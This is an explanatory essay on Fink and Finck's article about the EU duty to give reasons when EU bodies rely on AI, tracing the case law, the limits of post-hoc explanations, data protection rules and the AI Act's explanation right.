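# Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck on the duty to give reasons when EU administration uses AI

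## What is the duty to give reasons, and why does automation put it under strain?

*Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), by Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, examines what happens to the duty to give reasons, an old rule of European Union law, when officials start to rely on artificial intelligence. The duty requires a public authority to state the facts and the law on which its decision rests. The article appeared in the *European Law Review* (volume 47, issue 3, pages 376 to 392). Both authors are legal scholars. Fink was an assistant professor at Leiden University in May 2021, when she raised related concerns in a short op-ed, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021). Finck is Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Tübingen, where she co-directs the CSZ Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law. Her work with computer scientists includes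 a 2022 conference paper on the limits of explanations that a separate method produces after a model has given its output.

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck start from the observation that the law's controls on public power developed around human decision-makers. They ask whether the duty to give reasons can be meaningful when the EU's own administration uses AI to inform its decisions. They also ask whether EU legislation, in particular the data protection rules for EU institutions and the AI Act (still a draft in 2022), helps the duty serve its purpose. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that the legislation contains important safeguards but does not fill the gaps.

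### The duty and its purposes

The duty has two written sources. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) provides that "Legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based", which covers both general legislation and decisions about a single person or company. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) contains a right to good administration, which includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" (paragraph 2(c)). Paragraph 2 also gives people the right to a hearing before an authority takes a measure against them and the right to see their file. As Fink explains, lawyers read Article 41 as adding to the Treaty by giving the individual a right to a reasoned decision, and a breach of it may entitle that person to compensation.

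The duty to give reasons was new when it entered European law with the Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Mendes recounts in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction* that none of the six founding states had a general obligation to give reasons for every kind of legal act. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could bind governments and firms, and people could easily see it as a body of technocrats acting out of public view. Publishing reasons was one way to counter that impression. Paul Reuter, an early commentator on the treaty, wrote that the common market should be a "glass house".

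Mendes distinguishes three functions of the duty. First, a statement of reasons lets governments and the public understand how an institution is using its powers. Second, it lets the people affected defend their rights and the courts review what the authority did. Third, having to write it forces the authority to consider carefully the conditions behind its decision, as Karl Roemer, an Advocate General (an adviser to the Court of Justice), said in a 1963 case about tariff quotas. The courts have built most of their doctrine on the second function and have said very little about the third. Mendes considers this a loss, because officials make many choices that no judge will ever examine. The third function also matters for automation, because software can produce a result without anyone having thought the decision through.

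Article 41 binds only the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union ("EU bodies"), whereas most Charter rights also bind the member states when they implement EU law. National authorities must still give reasons, because Article 41 overlaps with an older general principle of good administration (Fink and Gentile 2023, *Article 41*). The EU courts developed that principle in their case law, and it binds national authorities acting within the scope of EU law. The Court of Justice made this distinction in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (November 2020), which concerned an Egyptian and a Syrian national whose visa applications the Dutch authorities had refused, though a few of its judgments seem to assume that Article 41 itself binds the member states. For a visa applicant, the difference is mostly in the legal name of the duty. Fink and Finck concentrate on EU bodies, to which both the Treaty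 and the Charter apply directly.

### What the courts demand

The usual reference for what counts as adequate reasons is *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission*, a cartel case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2011. In January 2005 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, fined the French company Elf Aquitaine and its subsidiary Atofina (later Arkema) €45 million jointly over a cartel in monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical. Elf Aquitaine held 98 per cent of Atofina's shares, and the Commission relied on a presumption that a parent company is responsible for the conduct of a subsidiary it owns almost entirely. It offered no separate evidence that Elf Aquitaine had been involved in Atofina's business conduct.

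A company can rebut that presumption. Elf Aquitaine tried to do so by arguing, among other things, that it was a pure holding company, that Atofina could sign contracts without its approval, and that Atofina was financially independent. The Commission responded to some of the arguments in detail. It replied to the rest in a single recital (a numbered paragraph of the decision's reasoning), saying that they were assertions and did not rebut the presumption. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, found that reply brief but sufficient.

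The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that a statement of reasons must disclose the authority's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. The statement must give the person concerned enough information to tell whether the decision may contain an error that would allow a challenge, and it must enable the court to review the decision's legality. The Court added that the person should in principle receive the reasons together with the decision, and that an authority cannot make up for their absence by revealing them later in court. The reasons must be logical and free of internal contradiction. They need not deal with every point of fact and law, because the required detail depends on the circumstances, including the content of the measure and its addressees' interest in an explanation. An authority may be brief when it follows a settled line of decisions, but it must explain more fully when it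 goes appreciably further than before.

That last rule counted against the Commission, which in an earlier cartel case had not fined Elf Aquitaine jointly with the same subsidiary, although the links between the two companies seemed no different. The Court described the disputed recital as a series of "bald assertions and denials". The wording made it hard to tell whether the Commission had weighed Elf Aquitaine's evidence and found it unconvincing, or thought the 98 per cent shareholding settled the matter whatever the company submitted. The Court annulled the decision as far as it concerned Elf Aquitaine. It did so without deciding whether the parent was liable, because the duty to give reasons is an essential procedural requirement, separate from whether the reasons are sound.

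This separation gives the duty much of its value in litigation. The main route for attacking a decision of an EU body is the action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU, which only the EU courts can hear. An applicant can argue that the body had no power to act, broke an essential procedural requirement, violated the Treaties or the rules for applying them, or misused its powers. Private applicants face strict conditions even to bring a case, and Fink notes that where an EU body has wide discretion, the courts examine only whether it made a manifest error of assessment. A judge who will not redo a technical or security assessment can still ask whether the authority has explained it. If the explanation is missing or incoherent, the court can annul the decision on that ground alone. If there is an explanation, the applicant can search it for a manifest error. But a demand for better reasons,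 pressed far enough, becomes a review of the decision's substance. Mendes describes how the EU courts have sought to avoid this by tying the duty to the circumstances of each case. She also cites Paul Craig, a scholar of EU administrative law, for the point that the Court has moved away from using the duty for substantive review.

### How AI enters the decision

*Evolving AI-based Automation* (Galetta and Hofmann 2023) describes how EU bodies were using AI at about the time of the article, drawing partly on a 2022 inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The EU's asylum agency had an "early warning and preparedness system" that assessed risk profiles in asylum and immigration matters. Frontex, the border and coast guard agency, used a system to assess situations at the external border, such as vessels entering EU waters. The European Personnel Selection Office, which recruits EU staff, was only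 exploring the use of AI. These tools differ greatly in how closely they relate to individual decisions. An assessment of shipping may never lead to a decision about a named person, whereas a tool that screens job applicants would contribute to such a decision each time.

A clearer case is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which a 2018 regulation created for travellers from outside the Union. According to Fink and Gentile, it partly automates the decision whether someone may enter. In 2023 they expected it to start operating at the end of that year, but it did not. A person would want reasons for a refusal under such a system.

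Full automation, in which no human takes part at any stage, remains rare. The standard example is the speed camera that detects an offence and sends the fine. Norway has gone further than most countries. Galetta and Hofmann cite research finding that most tax decisions on individuals there were already automated, as were more than 70 per cent of applications to the state educational loan fund. Galetta and Hofmann mostly expect semi-automation, in which software searches the databases, flags a case or scores a risk, and an official then takes the decision. The Italian energy regulator, for instance, uses AI tools to choose which companies to scrutinise.

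Semi-automation changes little on paper, because an official still issues the final act, and a person can still challenge that act in court. Galetta and Hofmann call this a *trompe-l'œil*, an optical illusion, because what the software did earlier in the procedure may already have shaped the outcome. How far it did so can be disputed, as a British case shows. When campaigners challenged a tool that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications, the ministry replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to *When is a decision automated*, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm are still unknown. The distinction between deciding and informing is important in data protection law, whose special rules mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human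 involvement. The duty to give reasons applies in both cases, and Fink and Finck's first question is about AI that informs.

The type of software also matters. An "expert system" applies rules that people wrote in advance, so an official can in principle trace a result back to a rule. Machine-learning systems derive their results from statistical patterns in past data. Galetta and Hofmann observe that algorithms relying on such correlations will not necessarily include a normative justification for a particular result. Legal decisions need that justification. If a system finds that an applicant resembles people who overstayed their visas, someone still has to explain why this should count against the applicant under the law.

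### The black box and automation bias

Fink identifies two ways in which reliance on AI can affect the right to a reasoned decision. One is the "black box" problem. The process that turns input into output can be so complex or opaque that people, possibly including the system's designers, cannot tell exactly which variables determined the result. An official who uses such a system receives a recommendation without an explanation of how it was produced. Fink and Gentile also mention intellectual property rights and a lack of expertise as causes. In those cases, an explanation may exist that the official cannot obtain or understand.

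Fink and Gentile give the example of a traveller whom border officials refuse entry because an AI system has labelled him or her a "security risk". If the officer cannot see which factors led to the label, the only explanation available is that the system produced it, and they conclude that this falls short of Article 41. The traveller knows less than Elf Aquitaine did, since the company at least knew that its 98 per cent shareholding had counted against it. The traveller cannot tell whether the label rests on a mistaken identity, an out-of-date record or a correct report, and so has little idea what evidence to bring.

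Automation bias is a weakness of the people who use a system, so even a perfectly transparent model can produce it. Fink describes it as the tendency to give a certain authority to an algorithm's suggestions, and so to neglect other information or signs that the algorithm is wrong. An official may well be able to write a statement of reasons that cites facts and legal provisions, but in substance it may still amount to "because the machine said so". This is harder to detect than a black box, because a court that reads the statement sees a justification and cannot easily tell whether it guided the decision or was written afterwards. It also undermines the purpose that Roemer had in mind in 1963, because an official who writes up a conclusion already reached by software has not had to consider the case.

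The law on damages could make such deference safer for the authority. The Union has to compensate people only for sufficiently serious breaches, in which the authority "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion. The Court of Justice has held that reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment, in those cases the Commission's, may exclude liability. Fink asks whether the same reasoning could cover an official who trusts an AI system without double-checking it. If it does, Fink and Gentile write, people could have little prospect of successfully contesting such decisions.

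## What must the reasons contain when an EU body has relied on AI?

Fink and Finck asked whether EU bodies can meaningfully apply the duty to give reasons to decisions informed by AI. Two years later, in 2024, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt noted in *Citizens’ Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration* that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had yet to interpret the right to good administration in a case about AI-based decisions. Anyone working out what adequate reasons would look like therefore has to start from judgments about human officials.

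### What the Court asks of human officials

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 2 April 1998* (*Sytraval*) arose from a complaint about state aid. In 1989 French companies and trade associations, including cash-transport firms, told the European Commission that France was subsidising Sécuripost, a security company that the French post office had set up. The Commission rejected the complaint at the end of 1993, and the complainants argued in court that it had ignored several of their objections.

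The Court's general formula is close to the one it later used in *Elf Aquitaine*. How much detail an authority owes depends partly on the interest that the addressees, and others whom the measure directly and individually concerns, have in an explanation. The Court did not mention a decision's harm, but someone badly harmed by a decision has a strong interest in an explanation. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt read the 2019 judgment in *PI* as requiring more specific reasons where the consequences for the citizen are serious.

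The Commission's decision was annulled because of two gaps in its reasons. Sécuripost employed officials on secondment from the post office. They could return there if the company cut jobs, so it would not owe them redundancy pay. The complainants had called this an advantage, but the Commission did not respond. They had also objected that Sécuripost was exempt from unemployment insurance contributions for these officials. The Commission agreed, and added that the officials' status guaranteed their employment. The Court held that this did not adequately explain why the exemption was not state aid. An authority can therefore breach the duty to give reasons even when it states a correct fact, if it does not explain what the fact means in law.

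The Court also limited the duty to give reasons. The lower court had criticised the Commission for not comparing Sécuripost's rents with those of its competitors. The Court of Justice replied that this was a criticism of the investigation, which is a separate ground of challenge. It also held that the Commission did not have to think up objections that the complainants would have raised if they had seen its evidence. This second limit could hurt people assessed by an AI system, because they may not know which data it used and so cannot object to them. But unlike the complainants at that stage, they have a right to a hearing before an adverse measure, and the Court still expected a "diligent and impartial examination" from the Commission.

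The visa case *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, also known as *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), is closer to the situation of an official who relies on a system's output, because the Dutch ministry had relied on conclusions whose basis it could not examine. Hungary had objected to one applicant's visa and Germany to the other's. The ministry sent both refusals on the EU's standard form, ticking the sixth of eleven predefined grounds, which covers applicants whom one or more member states consider a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. It did not say which state had objected or which of the four threats was at issue. R.N.N.S., who wanted to visit his Dutch parents-in-law, learned during the court case that Hungary had objected. He contacted Hungarian diplomats in several countries but got no explanation.

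The Court held that the ministry had to do more than tick a box on the form. It had to use the "Remarks" space to name the objecting state and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons "where appropriate". Applicants must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether it is worth going to court, and the court must be able to check that the decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The Dutch courts could not review whether Hungary's objection was justified, so the ministry also had to tell the applicant which authority to contact about remedies in Hungary.

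That solution works only if the applicant can ask someone else for the reasons. Hungary presumably had reasons, and a Hungarian court could examine them. An official who follows the output of a black-box system may have nobody to refer the applicant to.

### What Fink considers unsettled

The judgments set a minimum. In her 2021 op-ed, Fink raises two related questions about what is needed beyond it when an authority has relied on AI: what "nature and depth" the reasons must have, and what this requires of the system's design in terms of "transparency, interpretability, explainability, contestability".

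She does not define the four terms, but as commonly used they would lead to different systems. An authority could be transparent by publishing its code, even if few travellers could use it. Interpretability usually means that the model is simple enough for people to follow, while explainability often allows an opaque model with explanations added afterwards. Contestability concerns the person's ability to challenge the result, however the model works.

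How detailed the reasons must be largely determines how the AI system must be designed. If an authority only has to state the main facts and the legal provision, it could use almost any model, provided that an official finds independent support for the decision. If it must also explain how the system weighed the person's data, many models would be unusable. Fink thought that people's ability to challenge AI-supported decisions was too important to leave these questions to litigation.

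To counter automation bias, Fink suggested that the authority could also have to explain how it considered other available information and alternative outcomes. *Sytraval* is a partial precedent, because the Commission had to respond to the complainants' main objections. Fink's proposal would help even a person who has raised no objections, as is likely when nobody has told them what the system found.

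### Three explanations of one refusal

The officer who turns away Fink and Gentile's "security risk" traveller could explain the refusal in several ways (the details here are illustrative).

The shortest statement of reasons would be "We refuse you entry because our system classified you as a security risk." *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* supports Fink and Gentile's view that this is not enough. The officer has named a ground but given none of the substance behind it, so the traveller cannot judge whether going to court would be worthwhile, and a judge cannot check the factual basis. The statement may still be honest. If the officer only followed the system's classification, there is no further reasoning to disclose. The officer would then have to look at the case again, because better drafting would not cure the defect.

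Suppose instead that the authority has software that produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method generates afterwards. The officer can add that the factors that contributed most to the label were a one-way ticket, payment in cash and an earlier visa refusal. The traveller can then reply that the visa refusal concerned someone else. But the list doesn't explain why paying in cash makes someone a threat to security, so the officer has skipped the same step as the Commission did over unemployment insurance in *Sytraval*. The list may also be wrong. If the model relied mostly on the traveller's home address, the traveller will spend the appeal disproving factors that made little difference.

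The officer could also give his or her own assessment. The officer writes that the system flagged the traveller for a check and that a police record shows someone used the traveller's passport last year to rent a store for illegal weapons. The traveller said that a thief had taken the passport, but the authority that issued it has no report of a theft. The officer considered allowing a shorter stay and decided that this would not reduce the threat to internal security, which is a legal ground for refusal. This version comes closest to the standard in the case law. The officer gives the traveller facts to dispute, answers the main objection and discusses an alternative, as Fink wants authorities to do. The opacity of the system hardly matters, because the police record would support the refusal even if nobody knew why the system had flagged the traveller.

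But an officer who had decided to follow the label could search the file for material that fits it and then write the same paragraph. *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* offers some protection because the judge must consider all the factual and legal elements in the file on which the authority based its decision. A judge who finds strong evidence there in the traveller's favour can ask why the officer never mentioned it. The problem is harder when the evidence is thin. If the officer would have let the traveller in without the label, the label is part of the reasoning, and *Sytraval* requires the authority to disclose the reasoning it followed. The officer then has to explain the label after all, and may have only the software's list of factors to offer.

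### Why opacity is hard to cure

Finck had studied such lists with a philosopher and computer scientists. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), the resulting paper, distinguishes two settings. In a cooperative setting, such as when an engineer debugs a model, everyone wants an accurate explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as when a bank has refused a loan, the party giving the explanation may prefer one that the other side cannot contest. A public authority differs from a bank because it must examine each case impartially, but it still becomes the opposing party when somebody sues. The paper's examples of adversarial settings include university admissions and bail decisions.

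The paper concerns models that turn a row of data about a person, *x*, into a decision or score, *f*(*x*). An explanation method uses the data and the result to explain why *f* produced that result. LIME and SHAP, two common methods, estimate how much each input, such as age or income, contributed. Counterfactual methods look for a small change that would have reversed the decision. They might show a loan applicant, for example, that an income €10,000 higher would have secured the loan. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated *f* has no single true explanation for these methods to find. LIME examines how the function behaves around the person's data, while SHAP compares the person with a reference population. Both approaches are plausible, but they can give different results.

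The team showed this on standard public datasets. Using income data with 12 inputs, they applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large share of the influence to the first input, while another method, DiCE, gave the largest share to the ninth. On credit data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. An authority could pick a convenient one without stating anything false.

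The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a data point on which they agreed. On breast cancer data, a classifier trained to 96 per cent accuracy and the same classifier retrained on random labels produced SHAP explanations that were hard to tell apart, so a reader might not notice that the second had learned nothing.

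Bordt and colleagues argue that outside inspection does not make the explanations useful. To check whether the explanations relate to the system at all, an examiner must be able to submit test cases to it. An examiner with that access could instead test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

These small demonstrations on tabular data show what a provider could do, not what any authority has done. The team expected simpler, "inherently interpretable" models to avoid much of the problem, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings. They concluded that if the law will allow the user of a black box no discretion at all, the only solution is to forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. On that view, Fink's question about design must be answered before a system is put into use.

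### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can go beyond listing factors and write a full statement of reasons, with facts and legal provisions in their usual places. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) see a danger in such fluency. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, enabling people to challenge it, respecting the people on both sides as autonomous persons, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine explanations for the people affected serve the fourth purpose very well but the first three badly, mainly because giving reasons is supposed to discipline a human who has to think before deciding. People may accept decisions more readily without being any better able to contest them. The argument is most convincing where software has replaced the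 official, and weaker where an official really reconsiders the case.

Researchers have also examined whether models accurately describe how they reached their outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduces its work on the inner workings of large language models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In 2025 its researchers reported evidence that models have a "limited but functional ability to introspect". That December they described training language models to answer questions, in ordinary language, about their own activations, the numerical values inside a network as it processes an input. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can be informative, especially on complex tasks, but changes in training can weaken its connection to the result.

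In a statement of reasons, an EU body could not put much weight on a model's description of itself. A developer can learn from such descriptions even if some are wrong, but a traveller needs an accurate account of one particular output, so somebody would have to check the description. Even an accurate description would only explain what caused the label, and the officer would still have to show that this cause is a lawful ground for refusing entry.

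### Self-learning systems and passenger data

The Court of Justice addressed opacity on 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about an EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings. National units automatically compare these records with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A human must individually review every positive match. In a passage quoted on Verfassungsblog (2023), the Commission said the criteria draw on criminal investigations and intelligence to pick out passengers who correspond to "certain abstract profiles".

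The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court also warned that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the human review pointless and deprive people of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees, in particular when they want to challenge a result as discriminatory.

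The judgment also contains a partial answer to Fink's question about depth. Authorities must ensure that the person concerned can understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that he or she can decide whether to go to court. They do not necessarily have to reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. If the case reaches a court, both the judge and the person concerned must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work, except that the person need not be given this access where there is a threat to state security. That exception could apply to a traveller whom a system has labelled a security risk.

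Opinions differ on how far this exclusion reaches beyond passenger data. The European Law Institute's newsletter (ELI 2022) carried a broad reading, in which the Court "drew a red line for machine learning techniques". The exclusion is narrower. It depends on a word in one directive and covers systems that change their own criteria without human control. A model that developers train once, review and leave unchanged may fall outside it, although it can be just as opaque.

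The passage about Article 47 is easier to apply elsewhere, because that right also protects people against EU bodies and against national authorities applying other EU laws. A second contribution on Verfassungsblog discusses it alongside the Dutch foreign ministry's use of algorithms and profiling in short-stay visa decisions, which the Dutch data protection authority had questioned. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt think the judgment is likely to influence how the Court reads Article 41. The judgment itself gives some support for this, because the Court cited *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a case about visas, when it held that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work. But the Court wrote only that opacity "may" deprive people of a remedy, after it had already excluded self-learning systems based on the wording of the directive. It did not have to decide what an authority should do under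 a law that permits a model whose workings nobody can explain.

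## Do data protection law and the AI Act fill the gaps?

EU legislation could fill the gaps in the case law on the duty to give reasons. In 2022, *Reasoned A(I)dministration* found that neither the data protection rules for EU bodies nor the draft AI Act did so. Since then, the Court of Justice has interpreted the right to information about automated decisions broadly. The final AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, though it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet.

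### Data protection law in 2022

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and national authorities. EU bodies have their own version, Regulation 2018/1725 (EUDPR), much of which has the same wording. Article 24 of the EUDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An EU body may still take such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

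Articles 15 to 17 require an EU body to disclose automated decision-making when it collects data from a person, when it obtains the data elsewhere, and when the person asks for access. Each time it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. In 2022 it was unclear how much the body had to explain. The preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but Article 24 does not. An EU body could argue that a general description of the system was enough, which would not help a traveller find out why the system labelled him or her a security risk.

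These rules protect only natural persons, and only where an EU body processes their personal data. As a company, Elf Aquitaine could not have used them if the Commission had relied on AI in its cartel investigation. A model that estimates whether a subsidy distorts competition may use no personal data.

The word "solely" excludes many more cases. If an official reads a system's recommendation and then makes a real decision, Article 24 does not apply. The duty to explain the logic usually does not apply either, because Articles 15 to 17 expressly require that explanation only for decisions under Article 24, though the words "at least" could extend it to others. The person can still ask for their data and may discover, for example, that an earlier visa refusal in the file concerns someone else.

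The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) illustrates the problem. Its software will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and risk indicators. If it finds no match, it will issue the travel authorisation automatically. If it finds a match that staff at the border agency Frontex cannot rule out, a national official will decide, and the ETIAS regulation forbids that official to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. Every refusal will therefore come from an official, and the only fully automated decisions will be approvals, which nobody wants to challenge.

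A person who requests access to data under Article 17 could also get the explanation too late to seek annulment of the decision. An EU body must give its reasons with the decision, but it has a month to answer an access request and can take two more if the request is complex. An action for annulment must normally reach the court within two months. EU legislation, and in some matters an EU body's internal rules, can also restrict access, for example to protect public security.

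### The 2021 draft of the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 set its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, policing and migration. Fink published her criticism less than three weeks later. Article 13 of the proposal required developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. But "user" meant the authority operating the system, which the final Act calls the deployer. A border officer would have received information to help them understand the "security risk" label, but would not have had to pass any of it on to the traveller.

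Fink found only one transparency obligation towards the people affected, in Article 52, which required no more than telling them that an AI system was in use. It covered only systems that interact with people, recognise emotions, categorise people by biometric data or generate deepfakes, so an official could have used a risk score without telling the person it scored.

Article 14 addressed automation bias by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output and be aware of their tendency to trust it. Fink valued that the article explicitly recognised the problem but doubted that this was enough. She also wanted the Act to state expressly that the right to a reasoned decision applies when authorities use AI, "to avoid any doubt".

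The draft AI Act created a European Artificial Intelligence Board and required member states to designate supervisory authorities, but individuals could not complain to any of them. As Fink pointed out, EU law offers routes outside the courts in other technical or sensitive fields. People can challenge decisions of the European Chemicals Agency, complain about Frontex's treatment of fundamental rights, or go to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies use personal data. Under the draft, someone harmed by an AI-supported decision could often have turned only to the courts.

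### When a score counts as a decision

Two judgments have since changed what data protection law offers. Both concern credit scores and the GDPR, but they matter for EU bodies because the preamble to the EUDPR calls for "homogeneous" interpretation where the two regulations follow the same principles. In ETIAS, for example, the EUDPR covers Frontex's part of the work and the GDPR covers the national officials who assess the applications, so it would be odd if the same words meant different things at each stage.

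The first judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assessed her negatively. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the Court left the German judges to decide whether the score played a determining role in the refusal.

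Applied to public authorities, this reasoning would cover some decisions that an official signs. If border officers almost always refuse entry to people with the "security risk" label, the label itself may count as the decision. The body that produces it would then need a legal basis with suitable safeguards and would have to explain the logic behind it. Automation bias would therefore strengthen a person's position under data protection law, although it weakens the statement of reasons.

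There are two obstacles, however. First, SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. When one authority both calculates the score and takes the decision, it already has the information, so the gap that worried the German court is smaller. Second, a person needs evidence that officials draw strongly on the score. The most useful evidence would be how often officials depart from it, but the authority holds that figure.

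### What an explanation must convey

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held that this did not let her understand her score, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough.

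CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

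The Court of Justice instead held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. According to the Court's press release, the person must be able to understand which data the automated decision used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

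This is a counterfactual explanation, so it has the problem Bordt and colleagues found, that a company or authority can choose among many possible explanations. The word "actually" offers some protection, because a post-hoc explanation that does not match how the model reached its result fails the Court's test, however clear it is. But somebody has to find the mismatch, and CK could not do so from the explanation alone.

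Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to data that would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that considers information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. An EU body that buys a model from a private developer should therefore expect the EDPS or a judge to examine the information it withholds.

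Dirutigliano and Baldini contrast the GDPR's "meaningful information" with the explicit right to an explanation in the AI Act. *Dun & Bradstreet* narrows that contrast, because the Court held that the GDPR gives a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. But that right covers only automated decisions and does not require a legal justification. CK can learn that her address lowered her score without learning why an address should count. A public authority would owe her that justification, even if a private company may not.

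### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The adopted AI Act goes beyond the draft by giving "any affected person" a right to an explanation from the deployer (Article 86). But Article 2 mentions only affected persons "located in the Union", and most applicants for an ETIAS authorisation will apply from outside it. They can argue that they still have the right because the authority owing the explanation is in the Union, but the text leaves room for dispute.

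The right in Article 86 covers the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic. Annex III includes systems that assess whether someone entering the Union poses a security, migration or health risk, and systems that screen job applicants. It does not include competition or state aid enforcement, so Elf Aquitaine would get no more from Article 86 than from the EUDPR. It is also debatable whether ETIAS's screening rules count as "AI", because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

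A developer can avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. A tool that merely allocated applications, as the UK Home Office claimed its visa tool did, would fit this exemption well. But the exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so it would not apply to a tool that scores travellers.

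Article 86 applies only if the deployer has taken a decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. The word "solely" does not appear, so the article also covers decisions that officials make with the help of AI. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

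The deployer then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. From these, the traveller should at least learn that an AI system produced the label and whether the officer relied on it. The duty does not clearly cover how the system arrived at the label. Writing on MediaLaws, Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden University, gives the example of an officer who says that an ETIAS search led to the refusal and that someone checked the result manually. She thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would be no better prepared to contest the refusal.

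Demková attributes the problem to Article 86 being addressed only to deployers. An immigration officer cannot tell whether discriminatory profiling produced a match in ETIAS, but Frontex, which she describes as the provider of the algorithm, might be able to. She argues that officials should have to consult the provider. The final version of Article 13 would help them because it requires providers' instructions to include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output, though officials still have to turn that information into an explanation for the individual.

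Article 86 has two general exceptions. It does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, restricts the right. It also applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. For EU bodies, Article 41 of the Charter may therefore displace Article 86, though the words "to the extent" suggest that it does so only partly. The Charter duty already covers the main elements of the decision, but no judgment on Article 41 has clearly required an authority to explain the role of its software. Demková would combine the two provisions, so that an authority's explanation must also be good enough for the person to defend themselves and for a court to review the decision.

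Article 85 adds the complaints route that the draft lacked. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which for EU bodies is the EDPS. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervisory work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision on the individual case, so Fink's criticism of the draft still has some force. The EUDPR is stronger because if the EDPS does not respond to a data protection complaint within three months, its silence counts as a rejection, which the complainant can challenge in court.

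### What applies in December 2026

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force. It left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay affects the classification of systems as high-risk, the instructions under Article 13, and a new duty in Article 26 requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Without that notice, many people will not know that such a system was used and so will not know to ask about it.

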